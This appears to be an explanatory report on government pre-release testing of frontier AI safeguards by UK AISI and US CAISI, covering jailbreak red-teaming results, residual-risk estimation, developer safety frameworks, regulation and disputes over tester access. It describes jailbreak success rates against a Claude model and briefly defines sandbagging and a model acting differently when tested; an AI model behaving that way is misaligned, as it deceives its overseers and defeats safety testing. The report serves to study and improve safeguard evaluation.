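# Testing the safeguards of frontier AI models before release, and estimating the risk that remains

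## Government testing before release and the meaning of residual risk

In pre-deployment testing, people outside the company that built a new AI model examine it shortly before its public release. This testing matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a model that can do difficult, useful work can usually do difficult, harmful work too. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done this testing since 2024.

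AI companies add safeguards to their models to stop people from getting harmful help, but no safeguard stops everyone. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with the safeguards in place, calculated as the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people amounts to five expected deaths a year, even though nobody would die in almost every year.

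### The two institutes

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, initially within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when the minister responsible told UK Parliament that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit". DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four areas for testing: dual-use capabilities, societal impact, safeguards and loss of control. Dual-use capabilities, such as skill in hacking, biology or chemistry, can help attackers as well as researchers. Societal impact includes manipulation and bias. Loss of control means that human overseers can no longer constrain a system, for instance because it can deceive its operators or copy itself.

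The US institute began in the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It too was called an AI Safety Institute until 3 June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it CAISI, as Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In autumn 2026 it was renamed again, and its official page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI is still the familiar name. On that page, NIST promises to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The page has no heading for loss of control, although the British paper does.

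CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 the US center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

AISI and CAISI both depend on the companies whose models they test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model and relies on goodwill. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and in 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

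### The kinds of safeguard

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests, and this behavior generalizes imperfectly to requests the model has never seen.

A classifier is a separate AI model that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as harmful. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the main model's answer. The developer can retrain or replace either one without changing the main model.

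Other measures act on the customer. With identity checks, a company gives the riskier functions only to people it has vetted. In monitoring, software and staff review how people use the service to find misuse that nothing blocked at the time. The company bans the people it catches this way by closing their accounts. When someone finds a way around a safeguard, the developer patches the safeguard so that the same method stops working.

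Outside testers can test some of these safeguards much more easily than others. A team with a few weeks and a test account can attack refusal training and classifiers directly. It learns little about bans, which matter only to someone with an account to lose, and even less about patching, which mostly happens after release. Most of these safeguards don't work for an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can run and alter it, because the developer has no account to close and cannot recall the copies.

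### Testing capability and testing safeguards

Testers can examine two versions of a model. The pre-mitigation version has its safeguards removed or reduced, so that it answers all or most requests. The post-mitigation version has the safeguards it will have in public use. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI asked developers for access to both versions and the ability to switch safeguards on and off.

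An invented example shows why both are necessary. A tester writes 100 questions about breaking into company networks. The pre-mitigation model gives correct, usable answers to 70 of them. The post-mitigation model answers one when the tester asks plainly, and 30 after a team of attackers has worked on it for 40 hours. The 70 measures capability, which is what the model could do for someone if it had no safeguards. The 30 and the 40 hours together measure the safeguards, by showing what an attacker can get and how much work it takes. The 30 means little without the 70, because a model that knows only 30 of the answers and gives all of them has no working safeguards.

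Estimating harm from these two numbers requires further estimates of how many people would try, how many of those would spend 40 hours, how much the 30 answers would help them and how often the victims' defences would hold. Neither number counts actual break-ins, so residual risk is always inferred, however good the tests are.

Capability elicitation means trying to draw out a model's best performance. Much of it consists of building a good scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through many steps. Elicitation can fail because the testers did it badly or because of the model itself. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which would let it behave differently under test than in use.

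A red team is a group of people whose job is to attack a system to find its weaknesses. When testing safeguards, they look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker who has one does not need a new one for each question. Evasion cost is the time or money an attacker must spend to get a given number of harmful requests answered. In the example, it was 40 hours for 30 answers.

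The two kinds of test are easy to confuse. In December 2026, AISI published a test that used Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with serious defences and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026). AISI ran the model with its safeguards disabled, so this was a pre-mitigation test. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter safeguards and that customers who want wider access go through extra vetting (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*).

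That is a fair reply, but the Zero Energy runs don't show how long an attacker would need to get the same performance out of the public version. Even as a measure of capability, the result could be too high or too low. The network had no security staff watching it, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so a real company might have fared better. But Help Net Security notes AISI's warning that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI regards them as a minimum.

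### The joint tests of late 2024

AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and in April it signed an agreement with its US counterpart to test models jointly. Two public reports followed that year, one in November on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one in December on OpenAI's o1. The models are long obsolete, but the reports show what this kind of testing involves.

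The two institutes had a limited period of access to each model. They tried their tests on a practice set of tasks, fixed whatever was limiting the model's performance, ran the full set and gave the developer their initial findings before release. Each institute ran its own tests, and both compared the new model with models already on the market. The table gives the main capability results from NIST's two summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The figure in brackets is the score of the best comparison model.

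| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges, share solved | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| US: improving machine-learning models, score out of 100% | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering tasks, share solved | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning tasks, share solved | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

These results are useful mainly for comparing models, because a score of 45% on hacking challenges is hard to translate into harm. If a new model scores about the same as one that has been public for months, its release probably changes little, at least in the skills that the test covers. o1 mostly scored about the same as such a model, but it also solved three cryptography challenges that no other model solved.

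The numbers are also less reliable than they look. The institutes spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they warned that this could understate what the models can do. o1 had trouble using tools, so the testers had to work around this in their scaffold. The published figures are also inconsistent. On British hacking tasks at "apprentice" level, o1's success rate is 36% on the summary page and 46% in the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called.

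Only the Claude exercise tested safeguards, and they did badly. British testers took a jailbreak they had developed against the previous version of Claude and applied it unchanged to the new one (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The new version complied with 77.8% of the requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, when the testers tried each request once, and with 97.8% when they tried each five times. Jailbreaks sometimes make a model less competent, so the testers also applied this one to a set of hard but harmless science questions. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

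The American testers graded answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Without a jailbreak, 98% of responses to harmful requests got the lowest grade. With each of the four jailbreaks for which they broke down the grades, at least half the responses got a 4 or a 5. AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests.

Nobody had tuned these attacks to the new model, so a real attacker could probably have done better. HarmBench scored whether the model complied, without checking whether the answer was right, so the 97.8% figure does not show how many would-be criminals could have got what they needed. The institutes also tested only the defences built into the system, not anything else Anthropic might do about misuse.

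The government testers did not test o1's safeguards, and the version they had lacked some of the protections planned for release. Their results are therefore evidence about the capability of one early version and do not show what an attacker could have obtained from the released product.

Safeguards have improved since. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the UK government's DSIT in December 2025, reported that the time AISI's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. However, every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

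### From test results to residual risk

Estimating risk from such results requires a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, with what resources and by what steps. A safeguard that takes 40 hours to evade will stop a bored teenager but not a state intelligence service. The estimate also requires a figure for uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other means available. Testers can measure uplift by having some people attempt a harmless stand-in for the task with the model and others attempt it with only a search engine.

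Risk can also be stated in terms of uplift, as added risk, which is the difference between the risk with the model available and the risk without it. A model can have a substantial residual risk but a small added risk if people who misuse it could have got the same help from a rival product. A company's choice of which to report can greatly affect how safe its model appears.

A developer can defend its estimate of residual risk with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Test results are part of the evidence, but the argument also has to address the steps that the tests did not cover.

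Those steps are hard to fill in. Attackers adapt, so a safeguard that withstood one team for a month may fail against someone with a new idea. Testers tend to underestimate a model's capability, because users with more time and money find ways to get more out of it. The most severe harms are rare, so there is no long record of past cases to check an estimate against. Conditions also change after release, as the developer updates the model and other people build new tools around it.

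In 2023 DSIT warned that evaluations might not be able to "assure that safeguards are effective", and stated that AISI would not designate any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. A year later AISI judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to serve as certification. Both joint reports open with a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that a system is safe or fit for release.

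In Britain, developers still make that judgement. A committee of MPs wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit a deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* (2026).

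## Stating what the safeguards must achieve

Whoever decides on a release needs a standard to compare the test results with. In the invented example of the 100 questions, attackers spent 40 hours getting 30 of the model's 70 usable answers past its safeguards. The developer could call the safeguards effective because they blocked more than half of the usable answers and getting the rest took a working week, while a critic could call them ineffective because 30 answers got out. More testing would not settle the matter, since both have the facts right but disagree about what the safeguards were supposed to do.

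To make safeguards testable, someone has to specify who they must stop, what harm they must prevent, what the test assumes and how much risk the company will tolerate. In its draft guide for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST notes that misuse risk depends on people's motives, resources and constraints as well as on the model.

### Turning a policy sentence into a requirement

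Companies usually have a rule to start from. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) takes the example of a usage policy that forbids users to carry out malicious cyber attacks with the model, and turns it into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. This is useful because the requirement places a duty on the developer, while the policy binds only the user. AISI also advises developers to add the threat actors they have in mind and any assumptions they are making.

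Without those additions, a tester can't do much with the new sentence. Read literally, "prevent" means the safeguards must never fail, so a single jailbreak is enough to break the requirement. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. In practice, people would read the word as "mostly prevent", which hardly any test result could contradict.

Suppose the developer in the invented example fills the gaps one at a time. It specifies the harm first, because "malicious cyber attacks" covers everything from guessing a sibling's password to shutting down a hospital. It narrows this to breaking into a mid-sized company's network and copying the customer records. The testers can now write 100 questions about that harm, leaving out any that a search engine answers just as well.

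The developer defines the actor as one person with a year or two of programming experience, $1,000 and 40 hours to spare. This sets how much money and time the red team can use. A better-funded attacker may well succeed, so the developer must either set a separate requirement for that attacker or state that it has none.

The company then writes down its assumptions that the attacker has an ordinary account on the public product, has not stolen a copy of the model and cannot retrain it. If the company later lets customers retrain the model on their own data, the last assumption becomes false and the old test result no longer applies.

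Finally, the developer sets a tolerance, so that a test can show if the safeguards fall short. The finished requirement is that fewer than one in ten such people can get correct, usable answers to 20 or more of the 100 questions within 40 hours.

The tolerance also determines how big the test must be. Even if every hired attacker fails, the developer needs 29 of them to be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in ten, because if the rate were one in ten, the chance of all 29 failing would be 0.9^29, or just under 5%. For a tolerance of one in 100 it needs 299 attackers, and for one in 1,000 about 3,000. Few companies would pay for that many, so a developer has to rely partly on argument to show that it has met a strict tolerance. The calculation assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, but real attackers share what they find, and one universal jailbreak posted online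 could raise the success rate from near zero to near 100% in a day.

"One in ten" still describes the safeguards rather than the harm. The developer should use a quantitative risk model to derive this figure from the number of break-ins it is willing to accept.

### AISI's five steps

The first step of AISI's five-step process should produce a written requirement like the one above. AISI also supplies a template of questions for developers to answer as they go. A developer can do the first step badly by copying its usage policy, or by choosing an attacker its safeguards already stop.

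The next step is the safeguards plan, which describes every safeguard that the released system will have. AISI sorts them by function. System safeguards, such as refusal training and classifiers, have to work against someone who already has access. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, stop that person from getting access in the first place. Maintenance safeguards, such as patching, keep the others working over time. AISI leaves out security against theft of the model, so a requirement that assumes no theft depends on security work that this process does not examine.

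A plan with many safeguards can offer less protection than it appears to. For example, three classifiers trained on the same examples will probably miss the same requests. A useful plan therefore shows which safeguard covers which part of the requirement. AISI accepts that a developer may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of the parties. This is reasonable, but a tester who doesn't know which safeguards are in the plan may be unable to tell whether one failed or was never switched on.

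The third product is documented evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. It can come from red-teaming, from running the system on existing sets of harmful requests, or from automated attacks by other AI systems. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess the developer's. Existing sets of requests take little effort to run, but a developer may have trained its model on them.

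Testing components separately is also risky. Suppose an input classifier and an output classifier each catch 90 of every 100 harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, one request in 100 gets past both, but if they miss the same ones, ten do. The separate scores are the same either way, so only a test of the whole system can show how many requests get through.

A system that is robust at release may not stay robust, so AISI also asks for a plan for regular reassessment. Testing more often leaves less time for each round, a trade-off that developers already face when they test capabilities. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of capability tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, according to its log of policy changes (2026). A plan that only sets dates will also miss events, such as a new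 jailbreak or a new product feature, that call for an immediate test.

In the final step, the developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into a written justification for deciding that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI suggests showing this justification to outside reviewers and, where possible, publishing a redacted version. A developer that sees disappointing results could weaken the requirement to fit them. Giving outsiders a dated copy of the requirement before testing begins would make this much harder. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds on the five steps to argue that risk is below a specified level.

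AISI does not specify what that level should be. A developer could carry out all five steps conscientiously and justify a weak target.

### What developers count as sufficient

Twelve companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks from their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected the frameworks' wording in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table summarizes the standards that eight of the companies had set for their safeguards by December 2025.

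| Developer | Standard for the safeguards | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get, consistently, information that greatly helps them cause a catastrophe | How unlikely, and how consistently |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much risk may remain |
| Google DeepMind | Risk falls to an "appropriate level" | What is appropriate |
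| Meta | Risk falls to "moderate levels" | What counts as moderate |
| Microsoft | Risk stays at "medium" | How much help an expert may get |
| Amazon | Malicious actors cannot reliably draw out the dangerous capability | How often they may succeed |
| G42 | Safeguards resist attackers of rising strength, up to those with state support | How often they may fail |
| xAI | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | How hard the user tries |

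Some of these are more informative than they look. Microsoft defines its risk levels elsewhere in its framework. For chemical and biological weapons, "medium" means the model gives some assistance to a PhD-level expert working on a known threat, so Microsoft is willing to release a model that helps such a person a little. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, comes closest to specifying the attackers it is defending against. OpenAI promises to identify an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, which is the right kind of thing to specify, but its framework gives no figures.

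xAI does give a figure. It is easy to test, but it is a weak guide to safety. Someone who asks 25 restricted questions could get one answer without breaching the limit, and that might be the answer that mattered. The criterion as METR quotes it also sets no level of attacker effort, so a model could pass when people ask plainly and fail when they use a jailbreak.

The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's 2025 standard used "other available tools". That last baseline rises when other tools provide more help, so if a rival releases a poorly guarded model, Anthropic's safeguards could meet the standard more easily without any improvement.

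Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, the system that screens inputs and outputs for such material. A tester could check this directly by attacking the old and new systems with equal effort. But equal robustness may not be enough if the model behind the classifiers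 has become more dangerous.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses the risk left after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The practical loss for testers is that no measured result can by itself refute a "strong argument". Someone has to judge the argument, and under the current policy Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

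### A study of twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Two researchers split the initial scoring, rating each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two more reviewed the scores. Firm promises ("we will") earned higher scores than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

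Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54%, so existing provisions could make up much of the shortfall.

The findings about thresholds matter most for safeguard testing. No company scored above 10% for setting a quantitative standard for its safeguards against misuse, and Stelling and colleagues state that none specifies a measurable one. That seems inconsistent with xAI's limit of 1 in 20, which is measurable. Their findings about tolerated risk are better supported. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company states an acceptable probability for that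 harm, so each has specified only part of a risk tolerance.

Most of the frameworks used discretionary phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, where discretion does the most damage. Some promises also became weaker between versions. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to outside red-team testing of its safeguards, but the August version dropped this. Google DeepMind first said it "will" update its safety cases, then said it "may" if it thinks this necessary. All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

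The percentages deserve less weight than these details. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a careful company could score lower than a careless one that had written a more detailed document. They checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of this study, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score applies to its 2025 policy. None of this affects the quotations, which anyone can check.

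### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and they can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. METR reproduces the relevant measures. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must define the tiers by capabilities and may add other metrics, such as risk estimates. Under Measure 4.2, they may go ahead with development or release only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", with jailbreaks and retraining as examples of that pressure.

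A signatory cannot rely on a model behaving well with ordinary users. The Code requires the tiers to be measurable, but it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently robust".

California's Senate Bill 53 instead requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own frameworks. Each framework must describe how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before deployment, and uses third parties to assess how well the safeguards work. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies the size of the harm far more exactly than most companies do, but it gives no numerical probability for "foreseeable and material", and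 developers still decide how well their safeguards must work.

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Unless regulators insist on precision, this gives developers an unfortunate incentive to make vague promises. A company can visibly break a promise to hold attackers below a 10% success rate, but it can almost never visibly break a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards.

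### Whether the thresholds should be numbers

Stelling and colleagues argue that companies should explicitly state the risk they tolerate, as a probability and a severity. A company that does not state its tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot examine it. A stated number also lets readers see when a company weakens its standards. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, but the next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

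xAI's experience supports both sides. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer contained them. Vaguer language would have hidden this, but the specific thresholds still did not bind the company.

Developers mainly object that nobody knows enough yet to choose good numerical thresholds. Anthropic writes that it cannot give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or what safeguards will then be necessary. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is immature. The study by Stelling and colleagues lends the objection some support. A company that adopted the best available provisions would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis,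 and they accept that the methods for risk analysis may not exist yet.

Another worry is that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued. That is probably true, but it is a reason to apply the same thresholds to every company. The usual alternative, judging risk relative to competitors, lets safeguards weaken across the whole industry. Companies can also game numerical thresholds. For example, a company with a limit of 1 in 20 on a known set of queries can train its model on similar queries.

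Much of this dispute confuses limits on harm, such as expected deaths per year, with limits on safeguard performance, such as how many of 29 attackers succeed within 40 hours. Limits on harm are very hard to check because catastrophes are rare and the estimates depend on guesses about attackers, whereas counting successful attackers in a test is easy. The complaint about immature science is therefore a strong objection only to limits on harm, and developers could publish figures for safeguard performance now. Those figures would be somewhat arbitrary until someone connected them to a tolerated level of harm, but an arbitrary figure that outsiders can test and criticise seems better than the word "appropriate".

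A limit on harm can also be useful before anyone can estimate harm well, provided that the company decides in advance how to treat uncertainty. METR's (2025) sample framework for developers, for example, applies safety margins that depend on the level of uncertainty. Suppose the limit is one expected death a year, and the company's best estimate is 0.1, with a plausible range from 0.001 to 10. The model passes on the best estimate, but if the company allows for uncertainty by using the top of the range, the model exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. The company then has to strengthen the safeguards or do enough testing to narrow the range.

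## Getting the access, time and information a test needs

Testing can narrow that range only if the developer gives testers enough access, time and information. A team with an ordinary customer account and two weeks can check whether a model refuses obvious requests and may find a jailbreak. Most of the conclusions used in an estimate of residual risk require more access.

| What the tester needs | What goes wrong without it |
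|---|---|
| The pre-mitigation model | A useless answer could come from good safeguards or from an ignorant model |
| The exact safeguards planned for release | The result describes a system that the public will never use |
| Details of how the safeguards work | A failed attack may only mean that the testers guessed badly |
| Enough queries | Rare failures stay hidden |
| Exemption from bans | The test ends when the account closes, before anyone has studied the classifiers properly |
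| Time to test again after fixes | Outsiders have only the developer's word that a repair worked |

Testers need many queries to find attacks that rarely work. If an attack works on average once in every 1,000 tries, a team limited to 100 tries will miss it about 90% of the time, and a team with 3,000 tries will still miss it about 5% of the time.

Giving testers design details saves time and makes a negative result more meaningful. If a team that knew the architecture and could see the classifiers' scores still failed, an outsider without that information would probably fail too. But these details also make the measured effort of evading the safeguards harder to interpret. An attack that took an informed team 40 hours might take an uninformed one 40 hours or 400, and nobody can reliably convert one figure into the other.

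Exempting testers from bans has a similar drawback, since real attackers are not exempt. Testers can recover much of the lost information by counting how often the monitoring software flags them. If they were flagged 400 times while developing an attack, and the company normally closes an account after 20 flags, a real attacker would have lost about 20 accounts.

### Why the unguarded model is not enough

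Suppose a second company's model, without safeguards, also gives usable answers to 70 of the 100 questions about breaking into networks. Its safeguards are much better, so 40 hours of attack get only two answers out of it instead of 30. A tester who has only the two pre-mitigation models will record 70 for both and won't be able to tell which company has the better safeguards.

The 70 does set a ceiling on how many usable answers attackers can get, provided that the testers elicited the model's capability well. If the ceiling were three, the tester could reasonably conclude that the safeguards hardly matter. Pre-mitigation access alone can therefore be enough to show that a weak model poses little risk, but for a strong model, the kind governments worry about, it can only show that good safeguards are necessary.

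Testers need a version of the model without safeguards for safeguard tests too. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) notes that such versions helped government teams score harmful outputs precisely. They also let testers develop an attack on an unprotected model before refining it against increasingly strong defences.

### What AISI received in 2025

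The fullest public descriptions of good access date from September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI supplied prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy on biological misuse. AISI could read the reasoning of the monitoring models that decide what to block. OpenAI switched off individual safeguards on request, so testers could examine one part at a time, and disabled its system for banning accounts.

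Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI a comparable package, which included models at every level of protection, documents on the safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and direct access to classifier scores.

These are the companies' own accounts, and both had good reason to present the collaboration favourably. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but adds little.

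Time was as important as information. AISI's work with OpenAI continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The testers filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open during critical phases, and both companies concluded that ongoing work finds more than a single pre-launch evaluation.

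When a developer works this closely with one testing team, its safeguards may end up fitted to that team's attacks. By August, OpenAI had spent three months fixing the weaknesses AISI found, so AISI's difficulty in finding new universal jailbreaks may overstate how hard it would be for an attacker with different ideas. A second team that had taken no part in the repairs would give a fairer final test.

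### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI has a wider set of agreements, but far less is public about what it does with them. According to NIST, under the first two, signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, the US institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. That gave CAISI agreements with five developers, not including Meta.

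NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

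All of this suits capability testing well. The announcement does not mention access to the safeguards planned for release, details of their design or time to retest them. CAISI does sometimes test safeguards, and in 2025 it attacked both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, but the 40 evaluations may not all have tested safeguards.

Outsiders soon had even less information. Within a week, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website, according to CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. White House officials had ordered the removal, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times carried in June as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The story also reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing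 its model assessments while agencies implemented a new executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally.

The story relies on unnamed sources, but CAISI's later silence is consistent with it. A tester that publishes nothing can still help a developer fix its safeguards. But outsiders can't use the tester's findings in their own estimates of residual risk, because they don't know which version it tested, for how long, or whether it attacked the safeguards.

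### The executive order and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. The order states that nothing in the section covering these arrangements authorises a mandatory licence.

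The government's 30-day window under the order ends on the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who get it early so that they can strengthen their defences. News reports usually describe the window as the 30 days before public release, but it could end well before the public gets the model, and possibly before the developer has finished the safeguards.

Thirty days is also short for testing safeguards. If one round of attack, repair and retest takes two weeks, there is time for two rounds. AISI and OpenAI had about three months in 2025. The White House had originally proposed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*.

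The order doesn't provide for testing safeguards, and its benchmarks don't cover biological or chemical risks. A longer window would not have changed that. Capability benchmarks still help identify the models that need strong safeguards, but a developer could cooperate with every provision of the order and the government might still not know whether the safeguards work.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its tests as assessments of offensive capability, so the framework appears to be as narrow as the order. Outsiders cannot be certain, because the official who confirmed its completion gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The Croatian site tportal, relaying Axios, reported that only developers and researchers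 who needed the criteria and the assessment method would see them (*Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror the evaluations already under way (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

CBS News noted that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. That month the government released 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The records revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had since declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement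 with the nonprofit.

Developers could train their models on benchmark questions, which is a decent argument for keeping the questions secret, but it does not justify hiding whether the framework tests safeguards at all.

### The dispute over AISI's access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. Politico first reported the request the week the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration said it wanted to make sure American models were secure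 before partners received them.

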